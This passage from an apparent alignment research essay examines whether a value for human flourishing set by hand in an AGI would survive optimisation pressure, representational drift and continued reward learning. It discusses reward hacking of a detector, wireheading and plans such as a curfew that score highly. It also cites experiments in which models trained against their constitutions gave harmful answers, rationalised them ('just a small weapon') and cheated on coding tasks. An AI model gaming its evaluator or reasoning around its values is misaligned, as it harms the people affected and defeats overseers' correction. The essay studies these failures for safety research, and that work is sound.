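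These experiments probably understate what an AGI could do. The researchers optimised text from ordinary language models, whereas an AGI could come up with plans that no person would think of, and carrying one out would change the world in which the detector has to work. But a detector that reads an AGI's whole world model has far more information to use than a reward model with a few billion parameters. Even so, a small experiment with the robot-control model Octo-Base suggests that access to a system's internal activity doesn't guarantee that a detector will be reliable.

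### Does caring about people mean searching for a high score?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to building agents that aim for high evaluations. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he argues that an agent can care about something without searching for whatever gets the highest score from its own evaluator.

A father choosing a school for his daughter pictures her at each one and picks the one where he thinks she would be happiest. In some sense he is using an internal evaluator, since some of these thoughts feel better than others. But he isn't searching for the experience that would give him the strongest possible feeling that she is happy. If he were, he might consider hiring a more cheerful child to play her part. If that idea occurred to him, he would find it horrible, because he would judge it as someone who loves his daughter.

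Byrnes's AGI resembles the father in that its planner comes up with thoughts one at a time and its value function scores what each thought is about. Nothing in this design makes the AGI try to maximize the score itself. If the AGI thought about finding an input that would fool its flourishing detector, it would score that plan by what the plan would do for people, and would presumably find it pointless. So the reply removes one danger, that of an AGI setting out to find flaws in its own values.

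Selection still favors plans that the detector overrates. In the toy search, the planner kept the plan with the highest score, without aiming to exploit the detector's errors, and half of that score was error. Similarly, if the father could consider a million schools, his favorite would appeal to him partly because he had overestimated it.

He is safer mainly because he considers only about five schools, all designed by other people. A planner that ranks thoughts by valence doesn't have to compare every possible plan, but a more capable one will consider more plans, including stranger ones. Valence also influences which thoughts come next. If a slightly altered plan scores a little higher, the AGI will continue from there, and many small improvements in score can take it far from its original plan. An AGI could arrive at a frozen society this way, by adding protections that each look sensible.

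The father can also learn to correct for his enthusiasm. If he knows that people tend to overrate the option they like best, especially when they know little about it, he can lower his estimates accordingly. An AGI could do the same with the formula for expected true value. In a toy example, a familiar plan scores 4 and its error has a variance of 1, so its expected value is 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2. A strange plan scores 6, but its error has a variance of 5, so its expected value is 6 × 1/(1 + 5) = 1, and the AGI should choose the familiar plan.

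However, the AGI will make this correction only for what it regards as errors. It has reason to allow for overestimating how much a new medicine will improve people's health, because that is an error by its own standards. But if it counts sedated people as flourishing, that is an error only by its designers' standards, so it won't correct for it. Turner's reply is therefore most convincing if the AGI already has the right concept and is uncertain only about the facts. The correction offers little protection when the concept itself is slightly wrong, which is the main worry about attaching a high value to a learned concept.

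### Would the AGI fool itself?

An AGI that wanted to see evidence of flourishing could get it by covering its cameras with pictures of happy people. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed levers to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains.

In 2012, Hibbard, whose idea about smiles Yudkowsky had criticised, proposed a way to avoid the problem. His agent would first infer a model of its surroundings from everything it has observed, then use the model to calculate utility, the number it tries to maximise. An agent whose utility depended directly on its camera images could gain by covering the camera. Hibbard's agent would predict that covering the camera doesn't change the people outside, so it would gain nothing by doing so.

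In both direct value setting and Hibbard's method, the designers attach value to a concept in the world model. Both are difficult because the designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and then match that description to something in the model.

Byrnes argues that the AGI would reject any plan to deceive itself, because the plan is a thought and the AGI would judge it by its current values. Someone who loves the moon would likewise refuse to be fooled by a paper circle on her ceiling. The argument seems right about an agent that values the actual moon. But the AGI's value function must then distinguish people flourishing from the AGI believing that they are, and Byrnes's simple averaging model is too coarse for that. The thought "I will make myself believe that people are flourishing" contains the concept of flourishing, so its average score could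 easily be positive.

The reader who replied that people often protect shallow substitutes, such as muscles made of synthol, also argued that we can care about something only as well as we can represent it. If someone tries to make people happy but can't tell a real smile from a pained one, in practice she cares about the shape of their mouths. The reader added that people under stress may retreat to an easier goal even when they know better, insisting that the paper circle is the moon.

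Byrnes answered that he can care about creatures too far away for him ever to perceive. He also thought the reader was combining three separate failures:

- the designers attach value to the wrong concept
- the system's short-term desires lead to results that its long-term desires condemn
- the system wants the right thing but is mistaken about how to get it

He accepts that all three could happen to his AGI.

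The reader doubted that valuing the wrong thing, thinking only of the short term and failing to predict the result are really separate mistakes. A man buys a burrito from a dubious stall, enjoys it, and is ill for the next four hours. He might have made any of the three mistakes, but the reader argued that the problem was mainly that he didn't picture most of what was going to happen, and that he wouldn't have wanted the burrito if he had imagined the whole evening.

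The distinction matters a good deal for an AGI, though. A better world model would have let the man foresee his evening, so an AGI that keeps learning should make fewer mistakes of that kind. Looking further ahead should also help it resist short-term desires. Neither improvement will help if the designers picked the wrong concept, because the AGI could then imagine the consequences of its plan in perfect detail and still want them. To its designers, it would seem to be protecting a fake, but it wouldn't be deceiving itself.

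### Searching less hard

If strong optimisation causes the trouble, designers could try to build a planner that stops when a plan is good enough, but the *edge instantiation* article explains why this is difficult. Suppose the agent with the cauldron gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed with a probability of 99.9%. The agent would still build copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron if that raised the probability to 99.99%.

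The designers could instead tell the planner to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. But flooding the workplace would also meet that threshold, and so would building a second agent that maximises expected utility. If any part of the system favours some acceptable plans over others, even just because they take up less disk space, the planner may well pick an extreme one.

Another option is to cap the score so that one enormous error can't outweigh everything else. The thresholds on Byrnes's assessors have much the same purpose. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result they describe, but warn that it can cause other problems. A trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, an AGI with a low cap on flourishing might rate preventing a pandemic no higher than opening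 a clinic.

Developers of language models usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail altogether, because a system can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely do something that gets an extremely high score.

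In the toy distribution, one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. A system that chose such a plan 1% of the time would raise its average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.15, compared with 12.8 for always picking the best of a million plans. If it instead chose a plan with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score would rise by just as much, and the divergence would fall to about 0.0003. The true value of its plans would be no better than before. If the system were an AGI, one such plan could be catastrophic.

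Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deal with this particular problem. A quantilizer starts from a source of plans that we believe to be fairly safe, such as those a thoughtful person might suggest. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. With *q* = 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was to begin with. This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the detector:

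expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the original source.

If one in a million plans from the original source would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. The KL penalty allowed a plan to become ten million times more likely as long as it remained rare, and a quantilizer rules that out.

In the toy search with normal errors, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of plans gets an expected true value of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for picking the best of a million. With heavy-tailed errors, it gets about 0.7, compared with 0.04. The quantilizer therefore loses a good deal of value if the errors are normal but does far better if they are heavy-tailed, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when nobody can measure the detector's errors in advance.

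But the guarantee is only as good as the source of plans. People's suggestions may be fairly safe, but if nobody would ever suggest a workable way to cure a disease, the top 1% won't contain one either. A smaller *q* brings in rarer plans but weakens the guarantee in proportion. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. An AGI that makes 10,000 choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. And if the plans come from the AGI's own planner, its learned values have already influenced them, so the designers can't assume the source is safe.

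An AGI that strongly valued flourishing would also have a reason to remove the restriction, because picking at random from the top 1% of plans regularly means passing over a plan it considers better. The *edge instantiation* article treats this as an open problem. Nobody yet knows how to make "don't try so hard" an instruction that a self-modifying agent would keep, or one that would apply to every part of the system and every agent it builds.

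## Does the link survive when the network's representations change?

Designers attach a value to a concept by connecting the value to a particular pattern of activity in the network. If the network keeps learning, a different pattern may come to represent the same concept. If the value is still connected to the old pattern, that pattern might now represent nothing, or a different concept.

A toy network with two units shows both outcomes. At first, the activity of one unit measures how well people are doing, and the activity of the other measures how orderly the streets are. The designers' flourishing detector reads only the first unit, so *w* = (1, 0), and they freeze it. As the network learns, the directions of both concepts turn through an angle *θ*. For a thought that contains an amount *F* of flourishing and *O* of order, the frozen detector now gives

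*d* = *F* cos *θ* + *O* sin *θ*.

A thought with 10 units of flourishing and no order scores 10 at first, 5 after a turn of 60 degrees, and 0 after 90. Order gains weight as flourishing loses it. Suppose the AGI must choose between opening a clinic (*F* = 8, *O* = 2) and imposing a curfew (*F* = 1, *O* = 9).

| Turn | Clinic's score | Curfew's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | **8.0** | 1.0 |
| 30° | **7.9** | 5.4 |
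| 60° | 5.7 | **8.3** |
| 90° | 2.0 | **9.0** |

The AGI switches to the curfew at 45 degrees, when the detector still gives flourishing 71% of its original weight. Its world model is accurate throughout. It predicts that people would be better off with the clinic, and a newly fitted detector could read this from the same activity.

Real networks have far more units, so a single concept is unlikely to match the old direction so closely. In a network with 10,000 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so most concepts would inherit almost none of the value. But a planner that selects high-scoring plans will favour plans involving the concepts that inherit more. In one of the bad outcomes Byrnes imagines for his flourishing plan, the frozen value ends up attached to something random, and the AGI fills the galaxy with paperclips.

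### Drift in the brains of mice

*Representational drift* is a gradual change in the neural activity that represents something familiar while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where the colour of the walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. They had already mastered the task and kept doing it well.

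The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which the task seems to depend on. When the experimenters silenced this region in other mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance. Yet only about 2% of the neurons carried significant information about the trial type on every day that the researchers identified them. A decoder trained on one day became less accurate on later days. It stayed above chance because most of the changing neurons gained or lost a preference for one trial type, and fewer than 5% switched to the opposite preference.

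Two of the mice then learned to respond to new patterns on the walls. The neurons' roles changed slightly faster within a session while the mice were learning, but the drift from day to day stayed about the same. This is mildly encouraging for an AGI that has to keep learning, although learning two new wall patterns adds little to what a mouse already knows.

The result was more extreme for smells. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (preprint 2020, *Nature* 2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded neurons in six mice over 32 days. According to the preprint, a classifier using activity from just after the first sniff identified 74% of odours on the day it was trained and 33% on the last day, where chance was 25%. The pattern for an odour turned by an average of 1.3 degrees a day, and the researchers estimated that the total turn would level off near 90 degrees.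 At a steady 1.3 degrees a day, the toy AGI would switch to the curfew after about five weeks, but nobody knows how fast a real AGI's concepts would turn.

The researchers also tested whether an odour's importance to the mouse would stabilise its representation. They paired one odour with electric shocks, and the mice kept retreating from it, but its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Daily exposure to an odour slowed drift to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but this difference disappeared after the exposure stopped.

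The mice may have attached their lasting fear to a representation other than the one that moved, so the fear doesn't prove that a value can follow a moving representation. The olfactory bulb receives smell signals first and sends them to several regions, including part of the amygdala. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses in the bulb over months. An AGI could likewise have a stable representation of a camera image, but no particular image stands for human flourishing.

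The amount of drift varies widely between brain regions and kinds of stimulus. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that in mouse visual cortex, responses to simple moving stripes can stay stable for weeks while responses to films of natural scenes change considerably. Some measured drift may also come from changes in how animals take in what they see, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that regions closely tied to sensation or movement need more stability than regions that handle learned associations. If they are right, and the same holds for an AGI, an abstract concept like flourishing would be more likely to drift than the concept of a vertical line.

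### How a readout could stay useful

Drift does no harm if it happens in directions that the rest of the brain ignores. For a readout with weights *w*, this means that

*w* · (*z*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *z*ₒₗ𝒹) = 0,

where the two *z*'s are the activity for the same thing before and after the change. If the toy network had a third unit to which the detector gave no weight, that unit could change in any way without affecting the score.

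In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), Rule, Loback and colleagues searched the parietal recordings for such a readout, a single set of weights that would recover a mouse's position, speed and heading on every day. These weights worked much better than they would have if the drift had been random, but significantly worse than weights fitted separately to each day, so some of the drift affected the readout. Adjusting the weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to match the daily fits.

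Simulations in *Stability through plasticity* show that a stable readout can be hard to detect when researchers record only part of the population, so one may exist even where they fail to find it. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) model a network whose connections never change but whose cells become more or less excitable. A decoder trained on one day's settings does badly on other days, but one trained across many days performs close to the best possible level.

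An AGI's designers could search for a stable readout much more thoroughly than neuroscientists can, because they could record every unit and save copies of the network as it learned. But a readout that worked for every saved copy might still fail on the next one. When Schoonover and colleagues trained a classifier on several days of recordings, the extra days did not help it identify odours on later days.

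The alternative is to keep correcting the readout. Rule and colleagues tested a simple rule that changes the weights after each observation:

*w* ← *w* + *η*(*y* − *w* · *z*)*z*.

Here *y* is the correct answer and *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the readout is too low, the rule raises the weights of the active units. The rule followed the drift over many days, but only because the researchers supplied *y*, such as the mouse's true position. An AGI can't observe the correct amount of flourishing the way a mouse can get information about its position by looking around.

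Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulate a decoder that needs correct answers only on the first day. Each neuron responds most strongly to a particular direction, and neurons with similar preferred directions tend to be active together. If a neuron starts firing with a different group instead of its usual one, the decoder infers that the neuron's preferred direction has changed. The decoder can therefore stay accurate long after a fixed readout has fallen to chance.

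A decoder can track changes more easily when a few neurons make large jumps than when all of them shift slightly, because noise can hide a small shift. Micou and O'Leary found signs of such jumps in recordings from the parietal and visual cortex of mice. With more gradual drift, the decoder would need more neurons or slower change.

Patterns of joint activity don't reveal every change, however. If every neuron's preferred direction turned by 30 degrees, the relationships between neurons would stay the same, so the decoder has to rely on its estimate from the previous day and on assumptions about how much a neuron is likely to change overnight. It may also be unclear whether the neural code or the world has changed. If an AGI's concepts of work and friendship are no longer active together, their representations may have moved within the network, or people may have stopped making friends at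 work.

On Byrnes's theory, people's basic likes could survive drift because innate circuits keep correcting the brain's learned predictors, for example at every meal. If designers set a value once and never update it, they remove this correction.

### Do artificial networks drift?

Drift affects a detector built for a language model only when the model is updated, but a brain-like AGI would keep changing. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes how a network's representations can change even after it has mastered a task. Once training has reduced the network's errors almost to zero, small random changes move its weights among the many settings that fit the training data equally well. In a simulation where the hidden weights drifted like this, a frozen readout became much less accurate, while continued learning kept the error low.

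*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarises other theories of why representations change. Networks may gradually shift towards patterns that use fewer active neurons, or new memories may partly overwrite old ones. Either could happen in an AGI that kept learning.

The probes in the Gemma experiment kept working on the trained model, which is more reassuring, but that training was short and had a narrow purpose. An AGI's representations could change far more over years of learning new sciences.

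Developers could fit a detector for a concept to one version of a model, then test it on later versions alongside a new detector fitted to each. This would help them tell whether the concept itself had changed or only the way the model represents it. If the old detector failed and the new one worked, the model would probably still have the concept but represent it differently. If both failed, the model might no longer have a concept that matched the labels, or might represent it in a way that neither detector could read.

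An AGI's representations wouldn't necessarily drift as much as a mouse's. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* found that representations in mouse prefrontal cortex changed as much during a week without the task as during a week of daily practice. The mice were still having other experiences during the week off, and their brains were still changing. A digital network's weights stay the same unless something changes them, so designers could choose which parts to update and how quickly. But an AGI may need to update much of its world model to learn anything important.

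Developers would also have a commercial reason to solve the problem. Drift would affect every value the AGI had learned, including the useful habit of charging its battery, and a system whose habits stopped working every few weeks would be hard to sell. An easy solution would be to let ordinary reward learning keep all the values up to date, but that might overwrite the value the designers had set by hand. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes writes that he is still quite confused about what happens to a desire planted in an AGI that keeps learning, and that he isn't sure he still agrees with everything in his most recent post on the subject.

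### Finding the concept again

The simplest approach is to repeat the original search with the same labelled examples. This takes little compute if the designers subtract averages, which *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the standard recipe.

They would have to do it often. If the toy network turned by 1.3 degrees a day, a week-old detector would give order a weight of 0.16, and a 30-day-old detector would give it 0.63. The examples could also become misleading. Suppose one is a film of a thriving village, and the AGI has since learned that contaminated water was already making the villagers ill. The film now makes the AGI think of a hidden disaster, but it is still labelled as flourishing.

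Another method uses inputs that nobody has labelled. The designers show a large collection of texts and films to a saved copy of the old network and to the new one. They then find the rotation *R* that best turns the old activity into the new, by minimising

Σ |*z*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *R* *z*ₒₗ𝒹|².

Applying *R* to the old detector gives the new one. This would work perfectly in the toy network because both concepts rotated together. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that earlier studies of individual regions found drift consistent with such rotations. However, Schoonover and colleagues found that the relationships between odour representations also changed, which no single rotation can reproduce.

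A crosscoder can handle changes that aren't simple rotations. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions of the network at once, so each feature it learns has one direction in the old version and another in the new. The designers would find the feature for flourishing in the old network and look up its direction in the new one. They wouldn't have to match two separately learned lists of features, which may differ even when they come from the same data. But the crosscoder could still split flourishing into several features, or pair two different concepts that tend to appear in the same texts.

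Both kinds of matching depend on the shared inputs. A concept that appears in one text out of 10,000 will have little effect on the fit, so the match could be excellent overall but wrong for that concept. And the old network has no counterpart for an idea that the AGI has just acquired.

Instead of searching again after each change, designers could train the detector alongside the network, as in the mouse simulations with small corrections. The detector would then never fall far behind, but it would need a steady supply of labels. It could use its own previous scores as labels, though small errors would then accumulate. Suppose, as a toy example, that each daily update recovers a direction with a cosine of 0.999 to the correct one, an error of less than 3 degrees. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their cosines multiply, and after a year the total is

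0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69.

The toy AGI preferred the curfew at about that point. The designers would have to check the detector against outside labels periodically, even if every daily update looked nearly perfect.

They could also try to stop the concept from moving. While the network learned to predict the world, they would add a penalty for changing the detector's score on a set of reference examples:

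total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × average of (*w* · *z*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *w* · *z*ₒₗ𝒹)².

A large *λ* keeps the scores stable but may prevent the AGI from correcting its understanding of flourishing, while a small *λ* can still let the concept drift. The network could also keep the old pattern active on the reference examples while using a different one for its actual planning. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though the value was attached to a pattern that no longer affected the AGI's thoughts about people. To rule this out, the designers would have to stimulate and suppress the pattern again and check that the AGI's plans changed.

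Regular practice with the concept might also help, as daily exposure did for the mice's familiar odours. But the representations of those odours still drifted, and the AGI wouldn't learn how to apply the concept to new examples by practising more with old ones.

### Agreement on the old examples

Suppose the new detector gives every original example the same score as the old one. Many other detectors would do so too. If *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the network's activities for the examples, adding any direction *u* to *w* leaves all the scores unchanged as long as

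*u* · *z*ᵢ = 0 for every example *i*.

In a toy network with 10,000 units and 144 labelled examples, there are at least 9,856 independent directions that the designers could add to the detector, in any combination, without changing its score on any example. Two detectors that differ only in this way could disagree completely about a new plan that activates one of those directions.

For example, if everyone who is doing well in the original films also says so, one detector might respond to how people are doing and another to what they say. If someone later invented an implant that made people answer every question cheerfully, the second detector would score the implant very highly. Even if the original detector was the right one, the designers could replace it with the wrong one without noticing.

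If the designers keep a copy of the old network, they can run a broader check by comparing both detectors on a million unlabelled situations and asking people to look at the cases where the scores differ most. This would reveal many faulty replacements, but some disagreements would arise because the AGI had learned something. If it discovered that a popular sweetener damages the kidneys, the new detector should give a lower score than the old one does to a town where everyone uses it. If the designers forced the two detectors to agree, they would teach the new one to ignore kidney damage.

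The check also covers only situations the old network could understand. The designers could keep using the old copy to judge the AGI's plans, much as the Gemma researchers scored the new model's text with a frozen copy of the original. Because the copy never changes, its detector can't drift. But if the AGI invented a new kind of medicine, the designers would be judging it with a copy that hadn't learned how it worked.

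### Who supplies the new labels?

People can easily say whether a village in a film is thriving, but they will find it much harder to label a plan that depends on science only the AGI understands. They could ask the AGI to explain the plan, but the explanation would come from the system whose values they were trying to check. If they let the AGI label such plans, its labels might repeat the detector's mistakes.

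A second AI could provide the labels if people had reason to trust its values, but they would first have to solve the same problem for that AI. If the second AI was much less capable than the first, it might not understand the plan. If it also kept learning, its own concept of flourishing could change.

People may be better at labeling results than plans. A patient doesn't need to understand how a drug works to know whether she can walk again. The designers could wait to see how a plan affected people's lives, label the results, and use those labels to correct the detector. They would still need to find harms that patients hadn't noticed, and some effects might take decades to appear. This could work for a drug that a few volunteers try first, but the labels would come too late for a plan that affects everyone and can't be undone.

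## Does continued reward learning overwrite the value that was set?

Continued reward learning could erode a value that designers set by hand in an AGI, even if the pattern of activity that represents the concept stayed the same. Suppose the man whose surgeon gave him a craving for prinsesstårta turns out to dislike marzipan. He eagerly buys a slice, finds it disappointing, and wants the next one a little less, until after enough slices the craving is gone.

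### How the value fades

Temporal-difference learning adjusts the value of a thought according to what happens next. The rule is

*V*(*z*) ← *V*(*z*) + *η*[*r* + *γV*(*z*′) − *V*(*z*)],

where *z* is the current thought, *z*′ is the thought that follows, and *r* is the reward the system receives in between. The learning rate *η* sets the size of each adjustment. The discount *γ*, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. If things go worse than the stored value predicted, the error is negative and the value falls.

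In a toy example, designers set the value of human flourishing to 10 and use a learning rate of 0.01. The reward function contains nothing about flourishing, so when the AGI thinks of it, no reward arrives, and the AGI moves on to a thought with a value of 0. The error is −10 and the value falls to 9.9. After *n* such updates it is

10 × 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 3.7 after 100 updates and about 0.1 after 460. If the AGI thought about flourishing once a minute, it would stop caring in less than eight hours.

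The value decays more slowly if one thought about flourishing leads to another, because the second thought still has a high value. With a discount of 0.99, the error is only −0.1, and the value takes about 10,000 updates to fall to 3.7. Without any reward, though, a hand-set value still ends up near zero.

The AGI can come to care less about people without deciding to and without its beliefs about them changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes contrasts learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes your beliefs but not your desires, with becoming depressed and finding that activities you used to enjoy are now unpleasant. You know as much about the activities as before, but you no longer want to do them.

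### Protecting the value

The simplest remedy is to stop all value learning after the edit. The value of flourishing then stays at 10, but the AGI can't store value on any useful step it discovers later, so it has to work out each plan from the beginning. Suppose a task takes eight steps, with ten options at each. A planner with no stored values might have to consider 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences. If it has learned that a certain situation halfway through is worth reaching, it can search for four steps that get there and then for four that finish the task, which is only 2 × 10⁴, or 20,000, sequences.

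Designers could instead freeze only the value of flourishing and let all the other values keep changing, but prediction errors would still occur. Suppose the AGI often thinks of people flourishing thanks to a hospital, with equal weight on flourishing and the hospital, and no reward or valued thought follows. With flourishing at 10 and the hospital at 0, the thought scores 5, which is too high under the learning rule. The rule can't lower the value of flourishing, so it lowers the value of the hospital until the two cancel out, at −10, and the AGI comes to dislike hospitals.

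The AGI's designers could avoid this by switching off learning whenever flourishing is part of the thought. But if the AGI does nearly everything for the sake of flourishing, that would switch off most of its learning.

A cap on rival values would stop any other desire from becoming as strong as the chosen one, but the cap has to be low. In the earlier example, the plan to recharge the battery for the sake of flourishing scored only 3, because flourishing was 30% of the thought. If the cap is 5, a plan made up entirely of favourite habits can score 5 and win. A cap below 3 would fix this case, but a plan less closely connected to flourishing would need a lower one. The designers would also have to limit dislikes, since a strong enough aversion to wear and tear could keep the AGI from helping anybody.

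The last remedy is to make the reward function match the edit. If the AGI receives a reward of 10 whenever its detector finds flourishing, the error in the toy example is zero and the value stays where it is. But this brings back the problems of using a detector as reward: it has to keep working as the AGI learns, and it mustn't trigger reward when the AGI only imagines flourishing. The edit also matters less, because the reward alone would have raised the value from 0 to about 6.3 within 100 updates. The edit still provides a head start, which could be useful if it avoids a period in which a capable AGI wants something else.

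### When the means outlast the end

An AGI that keeps learning will come to value the steps that lead to flourishing. Byrnes hopes it will value these steps less than flourishing itself, because they get their value from it. The temporal-difference rule gives this result in the simplest case, where a step brings no reward of its own and always leads to the thought of people flourishing. If that thought has a value of 10, the step's value settles at *γ* × 10, or 9 with a discount of 0.9.

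A step toward a goal can become more valuable than the goal if the step brings its own reward. Suppose an AGI does medical research to help people, and its designers have included a curiosity reward. If the research earns a curiosity reward of 2, its value settles at 2 + 9 = 11. The code doesn't record that research was supposed to be a means of helping people. An AGI reflecting on its purpose might conclude that it exists to do research, and that patients are useful because their diseases are interesting to study.

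The useful step can also end up with a higher value than flourishing if the value of flourishing is fading. The step loses value too, but later, because its value follows that of flourishing, which has already fallen further. The table continues the toy example, assuming the AGI updates both values equally often.

| Updates | Value of flourishing | Value of the useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **10.0** | 9.0 |
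| 11 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 3.7 | **6.6** |
| 460 | 0.1 | **0.5** |

After 11 updates, the value of the means has caught up with the value of flourishing, although flourishing has lost only a tenth of its value. Byrnes's hope therefore depends on protecting the value of flourishing, at least if the reward function doesn't support it. He mainly hopes that the AGI's other desires won't completely override its desire for flourishing, which doesn't have to outweigh them every time.

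### Do trained-in values survive later training?

Nobody has edited the critic of a brain-like AGI and observed whether further learning overwrites the change. In the closest experiments, researchers give a language model certain values and then train it further. A language model has no separate store of values that researchers could freeze, so these experiments are mostly evidence about values that designers leave unprotected.

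In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later reward directly opposes a value. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that required it to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, and prefer America and certain cheeses. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

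After 60 steps of this training, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of the same kind, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, they differed little. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm shifted toward harmful answers about as slowly, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

The researchers also made the reward partly agree with the constitution by continuing to reward the models for following it on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change further, but after 120 steps the models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the rewritten requests. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, mixing in rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

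Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution generated reasoning that the request fell outside the rules, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. If a brain-like AGI did the same, freezing the value it places on avoiding harm wouldn't help, because it would count fewer things as harm. However, reward trains a language model's reasoning directly, whereas in Byrnes's design it would affect the world model only indirectly.

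Some of the constitution survived outside the behaviour that the researchers rewarded. After the models learned to cheat on programming tasks, they still cheated on a set of written tasks only about half as often as the original model. They mostly kept their cheese preferences. The preference for America often faded, even in training that didn't oppose it. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one small model. They also deliberately used an artificial reward, and a more realistic reward might do less damage.

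Values can also fade when training doesn't reward their opposite. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, after which it scored 60% on a test of that compassion. Further training on examples of helpful answers lowered the score to 36%, while further training on programming instead left it at 65%, not a significant change. Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern on a larger multilingual test, with scores of 15% after helpfulness training and 30% after programming training. The main test had only 30 questions, and a single AI model graded the answers.

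Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training does more damage because it changes parts of the network that the model also uses for compassion. If they are right, the flourishing plan has a problem, because an AGI devoted to human flourishing would spend its time learning about people and how to help them, and that is the kind of learning most likely to disturb the value.

Other results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless, unrelated training eroded good behaviour trained into a 32-billion-parameter model. The behaviour held up better if the model had first been trained on documents about the principles behind it. According to Khursheed and colleagues, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that a small fraction of conflicting data could erase the effects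 of such documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. After further training on mathematics, programming and reasoning, the copies still differed on questions resembling the documents, but behaved much alike in most of the more realistic tests. It's hard to tell how much of the documents' effect the later training erased and how much never carried over to those situations.

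The most encouraging evidence comes from training that doesn't reward the opposite of what the model has learned. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on documents about the principles they should follow and on stories about admirable AIs. The resulting improvement in behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models kept getting better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good traits directly and report that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values survived in some earlier studies because the later rewards didn't oppose them. But in the toy example, the value of flourishing fades even though no reward opposes it.

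### Too much updating and too little

Designers who manage to protect a value face different problems. Byrnes uses the term "desire-sculpting" for the process by which reward keeps reshaping an AGI's desires, and he thinks designers can go wrong by allowing too much or too little of it.

With too much continued reward learning, the AGI's desires fit the reward function so closely that they match its flaws too. Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to find ways around whatever the designers do to prevent this, and he compares it to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". One advantage of continued learning is that the reward function gives designers something definite to study. They can ask which strategies would score highly, though they can't foresee strategies that rely on technology nobody has invented, just as a chess player can't predict Stockfish's next move.

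If reward learning stops too early, the AGI's desires depend partly on accidents of training, which could include the order of the training examples or even the random numbers in the network at the start. For example, two AGIs with the same code might happen to get their early rewards for different things, one for finishing tasks quickly and the other for asking questions. If their desires then stop changing, the first may always be hasty and the second always inquisitive, although further training would have made them more alike.

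Byrnes considers this a minor problem, partly because it mainly affects an AGI that fixes its own desires at some unplanned moment. Designers who set a value by hand have at least chosen which one to keep. He worries more that, with too little updating, the AGI will extend a fixed desire to new cases in ways its designers can't control.

He connects the two dangers to standard terms in AI safety. In *specification gaming*, continued updates make the AGI's desires worse. In *goal misgeneralisation*, its desires go wrong because the updates that would have corrected them never happened. One reader liked this division but pointed out that it seems to imply that a happy medium exists, when an AGI could easily have both problems at once. For example, it could have a frozen, slightly wrong idea of flourishing alongside newer desires that exploit the reward function.

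### Why stopping early doesn't solve it

A similar-sounding problem in machine learning is overfitting, in which a model trained for too long on a limited set of examples starts to learn their accidental features. The usual explanation is that the true pattern is simple, so the model learns it first and picks up the noise later. Developers can therefore stop training early or use other methods that favour simple patterns, known as regularisation.

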